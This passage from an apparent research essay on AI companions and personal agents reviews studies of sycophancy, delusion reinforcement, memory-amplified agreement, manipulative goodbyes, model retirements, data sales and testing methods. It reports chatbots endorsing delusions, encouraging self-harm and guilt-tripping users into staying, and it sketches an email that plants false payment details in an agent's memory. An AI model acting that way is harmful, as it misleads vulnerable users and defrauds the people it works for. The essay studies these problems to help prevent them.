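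Real conversations of this kind are harder to obtain. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. Conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Users sent 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

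The researchers sought out people who had come to harm, so these figures don't show how common such conversations are. It is also unclear whether romance makes conversations longer or longer conversations lead to romance. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) states that most cases begin with ordinary use and develop gradually, but that nobody has yet shown that chatbots cause the psychosis.

### Whether newer models do better

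*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by a partly different team, replayed extracts from 18 of these users' conversations to newer models. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which showed such behaviour in 32.3% of its replies. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond with the user about twice as often as Claude Haiku 4.5, an earlier and smaller model.

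Conversation length still mattered. The extracts contained up to 20 messages, and adding the 350 messages before them raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI had reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. The two tests measured different things, but GPT-5.4, a later model, also showed more delusional behaviour with a longer history. *DelusionEval* didn't test memory systems, so it may understate the problem for a persistent agent.

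Single-message tests can miss problems that appear in longer conversations. In Anthropic's figures from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that clearly involved a risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 56% of longer test conversations on the subject. The newer Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% and 86%. When Anthropic had the models continue real conversations about mental health struggles, some of which older models had handled badly, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Opus 4.1 36%.

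Opus 4.5 did much worse at correcting sycophancy partway through a conversation, succeeding in only 10% of cases. Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 37%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to training that made Haiku push back more, sometimes more than users liked. The 10% figure probably understates Opus's ability, because Anthropic hadn't selected conversations that needed correcting. Newer models are generally better in a crisis, but there is less evidence that they can stop agreeing with someone once they have started.

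### What memory adds

Memory systems (commercial examples include Mem0, MemOS and Zep) can make sycophancy much worse than a long transcript does. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated short conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked models a related question. They measured how often models that answered correctly without any history switched to the user's mistaken answer.

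| What GPT-5.2 received from the earlier conversation | Switched on science and medicine | Switched on moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The memory systems tended to keep what the user had said and discard the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user had admitted being wrong. This is unfortunate for someone like Nadia, because the people most convinced of a mistaken belief are the least likely to retract it.

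An agent can make this kind of error even when the user doesn't mention the belief again. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed a single misleading memory before factual questions. In one example, the user remembered learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. These memories raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of sycophantic answers from 24.3% to 52.3%.

These conversations were artificial, but a study with real users found a similar effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. It then gave five models a memory profile of each student and asked them for advice on personal disputes. The profiles increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference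 to GPT-5.1. Newer models may still be susceptible, since the later GPT-5.2 did badly with Mem0.

### Missing a slow decline

Nadia mentions her noisy neighbours once in January, twice in February, five times in March and almost every day in April. If her agent's memory merges repeated statements and drops their dates, it stores a single line about noisy neighbours, which is equally accurate in January and April but doesn't show the increase. The agent may also miss the increase if it compares each conversation only with the last one, because each day in April is much like the day before, so it needs to compare April with January.

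For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user who starts with ordinary worries about online privacy and gradually develops psychotic ideas. Three Claude 4.5 models began to treat the situation as a possible mental-health problem between days 3 and 6. GPT-5.1 Instant did so on day 7 and GPT-5.1 Thinking on day 14, but neither advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. Gemini 3.1 Pro took until day 26. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never did, and they became more emotionally supportive as the user got worse.

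Early recognition also has a downside. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended stepping away on day 3, when the user had only reported a bad night spent worrying about being watched through devices, and Sterna and colleagues consider this premature. Their test used a fixed script and one conversation per model, and it measures whether a model notices escalation more than whether it keeps track of dates.

Tracking signs of risk over time seems to help. *AI Psychosis* (2026) studied delusion-related language and found that adjusting a model's replies to the user's current score for such language substantially weakened its escalation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that similarly aim to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time.

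### Old permissions and false memories

An agent whose behaviour stays the same can also become unsafe when its user's life changes. In March, Helen let her agent pay the builder working on her kitchen up to £3,000 at a time without asking. The work finished in June, but she never withdrew the permission. In October the firm sent her an invoice meant for another customer, and the agent paid it because the permission still applied, even though she had given it for the kitchen work.

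An agent may not act on newer information even when it has been given it. In difficult tests of agents that use tools, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found 55 cases in which one memory system had supplied the correct, latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. If Helen's mother changes to a lower dose, the agent could have the new prescription on file and still order the old one.

Someone else can also plant a false memory. They might email Helen that the builder has changed banks, and the agent might store the new account number as a fact. If the next payment is four months later, the number will look like an established record, and Helen may have no reason to question it. The agent should therefore record where each memory came from. Text from emails, websites and documents should never be able to grant a permission or change payment details unless Helen confirms it through a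 channel she already trusts.

### Renewal, correction and steady conduct

Permissions should expire. A permission to pay a builder could end with the job or after three months, whichever comes first, while one to move calendar appointments could last a year. If Helen had too many renewals to approve, she would soon start approving them without reading them, so the agent should group them and show how it has used each permission. If she saw that it last paid the builder in June, she would probably cancel that permission.

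Letting a permission expire can also do harm. If the agent's permission to order tablets for Helen's mother lapsed while Helen was in hospital, her mother could run out. For tasks like this, the agent should ask Helen to renew the permission well before the deadline and, if she doesn't answer, contact someone she has named in advance rather than renew it itself.

Privacy already requires that people have the right to view and delete an agent's memory. Memory should also be correctable, so each entry needs a date, a source and a clear distinction between what someone believes and what the agent has good reason to think true. Nadia's entry could read "Nadia thinks the neighbours bang on purpose; the pipes are another possibility". The rules in *DyadMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory, would exclude one-off emotions and the assistant's own guesses. Bensal and colleagues found that sycophancy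 fell when the memory included the assistant's side of the conversation, or held a summary instead of isolated statements.

If a plumber later finds a faulty valve, the correction has to reach every entry that came from the original suspicion, just as a request to forget would. An evaluator could adapt the walnut test by entering the plumber's finding, then asking the agent for advice about sleep and for a message to the neighbours. The agent fails if it still treats the neighbours as harassers.

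An agent should be as careful with a long-term user as with a new one. After a year of friendly conversation, it should still ask for confirmation before making a large payment, question claims it would have questioned on the first day, and respond just as carefully to a mention of suicide. Tests of this need to span many sessions, because the problem can only appear once the agent has a history with the user.

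### Getting to know someone

These requirements leave room for an agent to change as it gets to know someone, as a good companion should. Most of the changes people want are harmless. An agent can learn a user's sense of humour, stop explaining the rules of cricket once the user knows them, and be blunter than it was in the first week. *Memadapter* (2026) gives the example of an agent that knows its user is a cardiologist and can therefore explain things more technically. The user's expertise is a good reason to change the explanation, but not to agree when the user has the facts wrong.

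Knowing someone well can also make an agent more careful, as it did for the safer models with Lee. People often rely on those who know them best to notice when something is wrong. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) discusses a man whose companion chatbot affirmed his delusional beliefs, and notes that a human confidant might have asked probing questions or shown concern.

It is reasonable for an agent to relax some of its responses as it gets to know a person, and a strict rule against this would be a mistake. Walter says "I might as well be dead" whenever England's cricket team collapses before lunch. A new agent should ask whether he means it, but if it offered him a helpline after every bad morning's cricket, he would find it unbearable and stop telling it how he felt. Once he has explained the joke, the agent can let it pass. It should learn only that he says this about cricket. If he says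 the same words on a November evening, when there is no match on and he hasn't heard from his niece for a month, the agent should ask him what he means, as it would have done on the first day.

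## Updates, shutdowns and leaving

When Walter says he might as well be dead after a bad morning's cricket, his agent recognises the joke. If its maker replaces the model overnight, the new one could respond to the same joke with a helpline number. Walter would have lost the agent's familiarity with him, even though his account and the agent's name were the same.

Four events can interrupt a person's use of an agent, and the provider has different obligations in each case. When a session ends, the person loses almost nothing, because they can return to the agent later. When the provider changes the model or its personality, the person keeps the service but may lose the manner they were used to, and much of what they had learned about when to trust the agent may no longer apply. When the service closes, the person can lose everything at once, including the tasks the agent was doing for them.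 When the person leaves by choice, they may lose their records and routines.

### Saying goodnight

The provider should make it easy for a person to end a session. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested whether companion apps do this. They had GPT-4o play a user 200 times on each of six popular apps, each time exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply to each goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

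The researchers classed 59% of replies as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline rate of 37% excludes Flourish, and the rate for all six apps is 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, followed by implying that the companion would be hurt. These conversations had barely begun, so the tactics evidently don't depend on a long relationship with the user.

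The researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and send a goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
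| Pretending to grab the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The hint made people curious, and the pushier replies made some of them angry enough to write back. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many were polite, and one assured a pleading companion that it had been "more than enough". In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to give up the app, so they may not even be good for business over a year.

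These participants had known the companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Its appeals to guilt had no detectable effect, which De Freitas and colleagues found unsurprising after such a short acquaintance. Such appeals could have a much stronger effect on someone who has confided in an agent for two years, though that person might also have learned to ignore them.

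An agent sometimes has a good reason to add something as a person leaves, such as a reminder that their tablets are due at eight. It should include the full message in its goodbye, so the person needn't reply to learn it. An evaluator could repeat the audit using accounts with a year of history, and fail any agent that holds something back, claims to be hurt or asks the person to stay.

### When a companion changes overnight

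In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka, which makes the app, removed erotic role play for all users without warning, and companions that had flirted with users the day before began replying "let's change the subject".

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive posts from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts did not rise at the same time of year in 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates is likely to explain the change.

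Their surveys suggest why people took it so hard. In one, 101 users said they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. In another, 120 users rated how much they would mourn various things if they lost them for good. Replika scored 64 out of 100, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. The researchers recruited both groups through Replika communities, so the results describe keen users.

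A later study by De Freitas and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, added the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the study covered 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, roughly 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

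These were words in posts, not diagnoses, and upset people have more reason to post. The studies also compared forums before and after, so they can't show how any one person was doing a month later. But the ChatGPT figures suggest that people can grieve for a model that wasn't sold as a companion.

Seven weeks after the change, Luka let users who had joined before February go back to their original Replikas. It could presumably have started with a narrower remedy, such as stricter age checks alone. That probably would not have satisfied the regulator, since Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and still bans the app.

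### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 became the default. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional, regardless of which model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

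In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One creative professional called the loss "a huge blow to business". Posts about the loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights. Lai argues that how a company makes a change can matter as much as the result.

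Wu's larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), collected 61,846 posts over eight months. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Both studies searched for the hashtag #keep4o, so they show why campaigners wanted the model but not how many other users agreed with them. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts.

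OpenAI said that just 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and the figure may understate demand if it includes non-paying users, who couldn't choose the model.

### What happened to Character.AI's chats

Unlike a change of model, a bankruptcy may remove the provider. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell nearly all its assets "free and clear" of other people's claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Those assets included its users' conversations. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, reports more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million held by registered minors.

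The attorneys general of many states argued that the company had promised users it would never sell their data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). One of its chatbots, posing as a therapist, had made a broader promise to consumer groups testing the service: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," as quoted by Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

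Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions on the use of Character.AI's user data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract contained none of them. The coalition, which by then included 41 states, also objected that a buyer wouldn't have to honour requests for deletion. The opening bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the day before Character.AI chose it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder, an investment firm called Octave Advisors.

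Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai says that accounts, characters and chat histories will pass to the buyer so that people can continue without interruption, but that under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer. The court still had to approve the sale, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December.

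This is close to the best outcome a bankruptcy could produce for adults who want to keep their companions, but a bad one for those who don't want what they confided passed on. The two interests are hard to separate, because a companion can't go on remembering someone unless its memories are transferred with it. But the company could have frozen each account until its owner chose to transfer, export or delete it.

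The protection for children also has gaps. It presumably depends on the age the company has on record, so a fifteen-year-old who signed up as twenty would have their data sold with the adults' data. As Jones points out, deleting a conversation doesn't show that its traces are gone from models trained on it.

### Leaving by choice

Friendships often end without anyone deciding to end them, because somebody moves away or gets busy. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, argue that AI companions lack such natural endpoints, which leaves the user solely responsible for ending the relationship. They quote someone who stopped talking to a Replika for a day after realising that its existence depended on them, and who worried about it being left alone or erased. The paper doesn't test its hypotheses, but other researchers have also found Replika users who felt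 guilty about deleting or neglecting a companion.

Knox and colleagues mention one precedent, the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet from the 1990s. Some Tamagotchis, if well looked after, grew up, found a partner and left home. A similar ending might spare people some guilt, but an agent that told an adult it was leaving to start a new life would be lying, and Knox and colleagues count deception as a harm. It would be better for the agent never to claim that it gets lonely, because then it would have nothing to take back when the person leaves.

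An agent that can act on a user's behalf is more complicated to leave. If Helen cancels hers, somebody still has to order her mother's tablets, and the dentist will keep writing to an address that only the agent reads. The provider owes her a list of every task in progress, enough time to hand them over, and proof that the agent has lost access to her bank and email. An evaluator can test this by cancelling an account, then checking a month later for missed tasks and permissions that still work.

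### Why continuity can't be absolute

People reasonably rely on continuity. Replika advertised its companion as "always here to listen and talk", and an agent that orders medicine is useful only if it will be there next month. Even if a provider's terms of service let it change anything, it can't fairly blame people for building routines around its product when it invited them to. Helen can reasonably expect her records to survive, her tasks to continue and somebody to tell her when the agent changes, but not to keep the same model for life.

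Providers must also be able to correct or withdraw an unsafe model, and keeping AI systems open to human correction is a general aim of alignment research. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. One user's attachment to a model can't be allowed to block such changes, because the same model is talking to other people and may be hurting some of them. However, the provider usually decides what counts as unsafe, and could describe a cost-saving change as a safety measure.

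So continuity can't be absolute. But this argument justifies overriding people's reliance on a model only when the model is unsafe, and a company may retire one because few people use it or because it is expensive to run. GPT-4o had safety problems, including a high rate of delusional replies in *DelusionEval*, but in January OpenAI justified retiring it by saying that newer models had improved and most people had moved to them. Neither reason was urgent, so 15 days' notice seems short for a model that some people had used for 21 months. Business and education customers could use it in customised versions of ChatGPT for another seven weeks.

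### A model that Nadia would fight to keep

Suppose the banging above Nadia's flat comes from a faulty valve that no plumber ever finds. By summer she is spending four hours a night telling her agent about the neighbours. The agent agrees that they are persecuting her, and she has stopped speaking to the friend who doubted this. Then the provider's tests show that the agent's model often endorses delusions. Losing the agent would distress her badly, because nobody else believes her.

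*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead people to oppose its withdrawal, which would make their attachment a safety concern. Nadia may be an example of this. But Walter would protest just as hard if he lost a model that was doing him good, so a protest doesn't show whether a model is harmful. The provider has to judge that from how the model behaves.

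Giving notice takes little effort and helps most people. With three months' warning, Helen could plan to check pharmacy orders more closely when the new model arrives. But the same notice would give Nadia three more months with a model that reinforces her fears, and its replies might well support the idea that the neighbours were behind its removal. A provider should therefore correct dangerous behaviour immediately and explain the correction the same day, but it can still give full notice of other changes.

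A gradual change might be gentler. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) states that no platform has deliberately designed for the end of these relationships. Its proposals, as listed in a forum summary, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, include "sunset modes" that gradually wind a companion down. The study relies mainly on Reddit posts, so it is better evidence of what people miss than of what would help them. In Nadia's case, a slow change would prolong the harm, and a secret one could confirm her suspicions if she noticed it. It would be better for a safer model to take over openly whenever she talks about the neighbours, while the old one keeps helping with her shopping until it is retired.

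In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel and colleagues ask for data portability and for clarity about how long a system will last. An export saves a user's records but not the agent's manner. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others grieved as if for a death, according to a study by Banks that Lai summarises. Nadia has a right to her records, but a new agent could learn from them that her neighbours harass her, unless the export keeps the label marking this as her belief.

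Access to older models is a good remedy when companies retire them for commercial reasons. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets organisations switch some of them back on for a limited transition period, and individuals could have the same option. Knox and colleagues also suggest insurance that would keep a closed service's infrastructure running, or a contractual duty to publish its code. Published code would let people keep a companion indefinitely, but nobody could withdraw it if it proved dangerous. Nadia shouldn't get the old model back, but she might still find a way to use it. OpenAI, for example, kept an older version of GPT-4o available to software developers after removing it from ChatGPT.

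Limits on selling relationship data hardly conflict with safety. Nadia's chats would show a buyer what frightens her, which would be valuable to anyone selling burglar alarms. A buyer should keep the original provider's promises, honour deletion requests, and ask users again before using old conversations for advertising or training. These requirements would probably deter some bidders and make a failing service more likely to close, which would be hard on Walter. Providers could reduce that risk by setting aside enough money to run the service for a few months while people decide what to do.

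The day of the change would still be hard for Nadia. The agent should keep its name, her calendar and its information about the rest of her life, and it should tell her plainly that it had been too quick to agree with her about the neighbours. It could offer to help her write to the friend she stopped speaking to, and the provider should have a trained person ready to talk to her if she is in crisis. She may be furious and take her exported data to a competitor whose model treats everything in it as true. The provider can't prevent that, but it can keep her account open for a few months in case she wants to come back.

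## How the requirements can be tested and enforced

Nadia's provider could find the fault in her agent by sending its model some delusional messages and reading the replies. Colin's agent would pass that test. When he says he can't face dinner this Thursday, it wishes him a quiet night and then chats with him about Waterloo, and both are good responses. Only a record of the whole six months would show that he has stopped seeing his friends.

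A reply test gives a model one message and scores its answer. A conversation test continues for dozens of messages, so it can catch a model that starts well and then gives in. A trajectory test follows the same person through many sessions and measures changes in the agent's behaviour and in the person's life. *Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) also proposes testing how the relationship ends, including how much warning people get and whether they find support elsewhere.

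A review of 91 sampled papers on emotional-support chatbots, empathetic dialogue and AI companions found none that evaluated users over the long term. The review covered only titles and abstracts, which may omit some measurements. But of the 60 papers that built or evaluated a system, 57 aimed to relieve distress, and researchers can measure relief after a single conversation.

### Choosing a reply by where it might lead

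Shielded Trajectory Sampling, a method that Picano and Niyato (2026) describe in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, tries to build the trajectory into each choice of reply. It assumes that a person's relationship with an AI is always at one of five stages:

- they use the system as a tool
- they attribute thoughts and feelings to it
- they adapt their own behaviour to its apparent social role
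- they become attached to it in a way that extends into daily life
- it displaces their relationships with other people.

Only the last stage counts as harm. The system can't observe the stage directly, so it checks each message for four cues, such as a vulnerable disclosure or a sign that the person is avoiding others. After every message, it updates its estimate of how likely each stage is.

It then considers five kinds of reply: reinforcing the companionship, agreeing neutrally, sticking to the task, challenging what the person says, and pointing them towards other people. For each one, it checks whether some sequence of later replies would keep the risk of reaching the last stage in the next eight turns below a limit, such as 5%. Because people react differently, it repeats the check with three models of how this user might respond and uses the worst result. For example, if the safest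 plan that starts by reinforcing the companionship carries risks of 2%, 4% and 6% under the three models, the system rules that reply out because 6% is above the 5% limit, even though the average risk is only 4%.

It picks the passing reply that leaves open the most safe and useful continuations, giving more weight to the more likely and more useful ones. It sends that reply, waits for the next message and plans again, so it intervenes a little at every turn instead of waiting for an alarm. If no reply passes, it points the person towards other people. Five kinds of reply over seven turns make 78,125 possible plans, so a neural network trained in advance estimates which first reply is best. The network's choice matched the exact calculation more than 90% of the time.

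Picano and Niyato tested the method in 20 set-ups, each with 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns. With a rough imitation of current chatbots, which reinforced companionship or validated the user 70% of the time, 67.7% of simulated users reached the last stage. Planning seven replies ahead with a 5% limit reduced this to 0.17%, or one user in 600. A simpler filter that used the conversation history but looked only one turn ahead did nearly as well, at 0.5%.

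The difference became large when the researchers made pointing people towards others less effective at undoing an escalation. The filter's figure rose to 9%, while the planner's stayed at 0.17% with almost the same usefulness score. Planning ahead would therefore matter most for someone like Colin, whose friends may stop keeping a chair for him.

### What simulated users cannot show

Picano and Niyato set the rules that the simulated users followed. A reinforcing reply made escalation 7.4 times as likely as a neutral reply did, a figure taken from the chat logs of people whom chatbots had reportedly harmed. The researchers found no published figure for how often a neutral reply leads to escalation, so they set it at 6% and adjusted it for each type of user. The simulation can show which method works best if warmth leads people to replace their friends, but not whether warmth has that effect.

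The usefulness scores are assumptions too. Reinforcing companionship scored 1.00 and pointing the person towards other people scored 0.25, but no real user had rated either. Even in a simulation built around the method's own five stages, its best estimate of the user's stage was wrong in 44% of turns in one set-up. The model also measures time in turns rather than days, so it would treat ten mentions of low mood in one night the same as ten over ten weeks. Picano and Niyato accept that the method still needs validation on data from real users over time.

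Simulated users are better suited to testing how an agent behaves than how it affects people. Testers can have them say goodbye 200 times and record whether the agent pleads with them to stay, or have them describe the same quarrel from Peter's side and then from Anna's and compare its responses. But simulated users have no real friendships that an agent could damage, and unless they are programmed to, they won't get fed up and delete an agent that keeps telling them to call their brother. To measure these effects, a company has to study real people, for example by randomly choosing who gets a new feature first.

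### Counting where people take their troubles

Such a study can also measure how often people turn to the agent when they are upset. Wang and colleagues propose dividing the number of emotional episodes a person takes to the agent by the total number, including those the person handles alone or takes to other people. If someone has ten episodes in a month and takes six to the agent, the score is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6.

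Walter and Colin could both score 0.6, although the agent has changed their lives in very different ways.

| | Taken to the agent | Handled alone | Taken to other people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter, before the agent | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Walter, now | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Colin, before the agent | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Colin, now | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |

Walter talks to his carer and his niece as much as before, and he spends fewer bad evenings alone. Colin has stopped taking six of his troubles to his friends. Figures from before they signed up make the difference between the two men obvious, but a company that began collecting data only at sign-up would not have those figures.

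Wang and colleagues call the score a measure of exposure and say it needs interpreting alongside changes in the person's ability to cope, control over their own decisions and access to human support. For example, a woman who asks her agent for help with six panic attacks might be learning to manage the seventh without it. Wang and colleagues would also let users adjust the acceptable limit. A fixed legal maximum of 0.5 would force Walter's agent to turn him away one time in six without helping anyone.

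The measure can also mislead because it averages the scores from each period, so a week with few troubles counts as much as a week with many. Someone who takes their only trouble to the agent one week (a score of 1.0) and two out of ten the next (0.2) averages 0.6, although they took only three of their eleven troubles to the agent.

The hardest part is collecting the numbers. The agent knows about the six episodes Walter brought to it but not about the other four. He could keep a diary, though people forget entries. The agent could also read his messages and listen to his phone calls, but that would be too much surveillance for calculating one fraction.

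### What companies measure

Companies already have some of the relevant data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a category called emotional reliance, which covers signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment.

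That is 1,500 people in every million, but a weekly figure gives little information about how individuals change over time. The yearly figure could be anywhere from about 0.15%, if the same people show the signs every week, to 7.8%, if different people show them each week. The low end would suggest a small group with a lasting problem, and the high end a brief experience that many people go through. OpenAI could find out which by following accounts over time.

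OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations. Automated graders rated 97% of the updated GPT-5's responses acceptable, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models, which improves on testing only for suicide and self-harm.

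But these scores measure whether a reply follows OpenAI's guidelines, and clinicians who rated replies on mental health, suicide and reliance agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. In one of OpenAI's examples of a good reply, the model tells a user who prefers talking to AI that they deserve connection with other people too, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A therapist could sensibly ask this, but the question also invites the user to keep chatting. Only a longer study could show whether replies like this lead people to see their friends more often.

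Anthropic uses longer tests, in which one Claude model plays a user in a worrying scenario for dozens of exchanges with the model under test. Another model grades the transcript, and people check some of the grades. The Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. These figures are relative, so they don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic ran its suicide and self-harm tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives in its app. This isolates the model's own tendencies, but people use the model with those instructions and, increasingly, with a memory of earlier conversations.

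### What outsiders can check, and the cost in privacy

Anthropic has released a version of its audit tool, Petri, so anyone can run the same kind of test on other companies' models. Outsiders can also cancel an account and look for permissions that still work, or ask an agent to forget a walnut allergy and check whether it does. Tests of drift take longer because the tester first has to build up a few months of history in the account. A regulator could speed this up by requiring companies to let auditors load a prepared history into a test account.

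Outsiders can't check the 0.15% figure, because they don't have the conversations or the system that sorted them. Even with both, they would have trouble, because, as OpenAI points out, when a problem is rare, a detector sensitive enough to be useful will also flag many people who don't have it. If 1,500 people in a million have the problem, a detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,200 people who have it and 9,985 who don't, so about nine in ten of its alerts would be false.

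If an employee read the chats behind every alert, they would read what nearly 10,000 people in each million had confided, for no reason. Such weak evidence should therefore lead to a mild response, such as the agent asking the person how things are going with their friends. But a clear threat to someone's life may justify having a human read the chat immediately.

Following trajectories also requires someone to store people's histories. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of surveillance and call for explicit consent, minimal data collection, and user control over both the agent's memory and any follow-up questions. A history that could reveal Colin's withdrawal from his friends could also be sold if the company went bankrupt. The agent could do the counting on his own device and send the company only totals. To estimate how common harm is, independent researchers could pay a few thousand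 volunteers to share their logs and keep diaries for a year, without reading anyone else's conversations.

### What the laws require

California, New York and China regulate AI companions in quite different ways. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) became law in October 2025. The main duties in New York's law are in two short sections, the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) and *Notifications* (2025). China's rules on human-like interactive AI took effect on 15 July 2026. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a law firm's full Japanese translation of them.

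| | California (SB 243 as signed) | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | AI companions, but not systems mainly for efficiency, research or technical help | Services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction |
| Disclosure that it is an AI | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always to known minors | At the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | To everyone, with a prominent reminder if signs of dependence appear |
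| Breaks | Reminder every three hours for known minors | None; the three-hour notice only says that the user isn't talking to a human | Reminder about time spent after every two hours of continuous use |
| Crises | Refer the person to a crisis service; publish the procedure | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer the person to a crisis service | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
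| Minors | Reasonable measures against sexual content; warning that companions may not suit some minors | No separate duties | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent for other services under age 14 |
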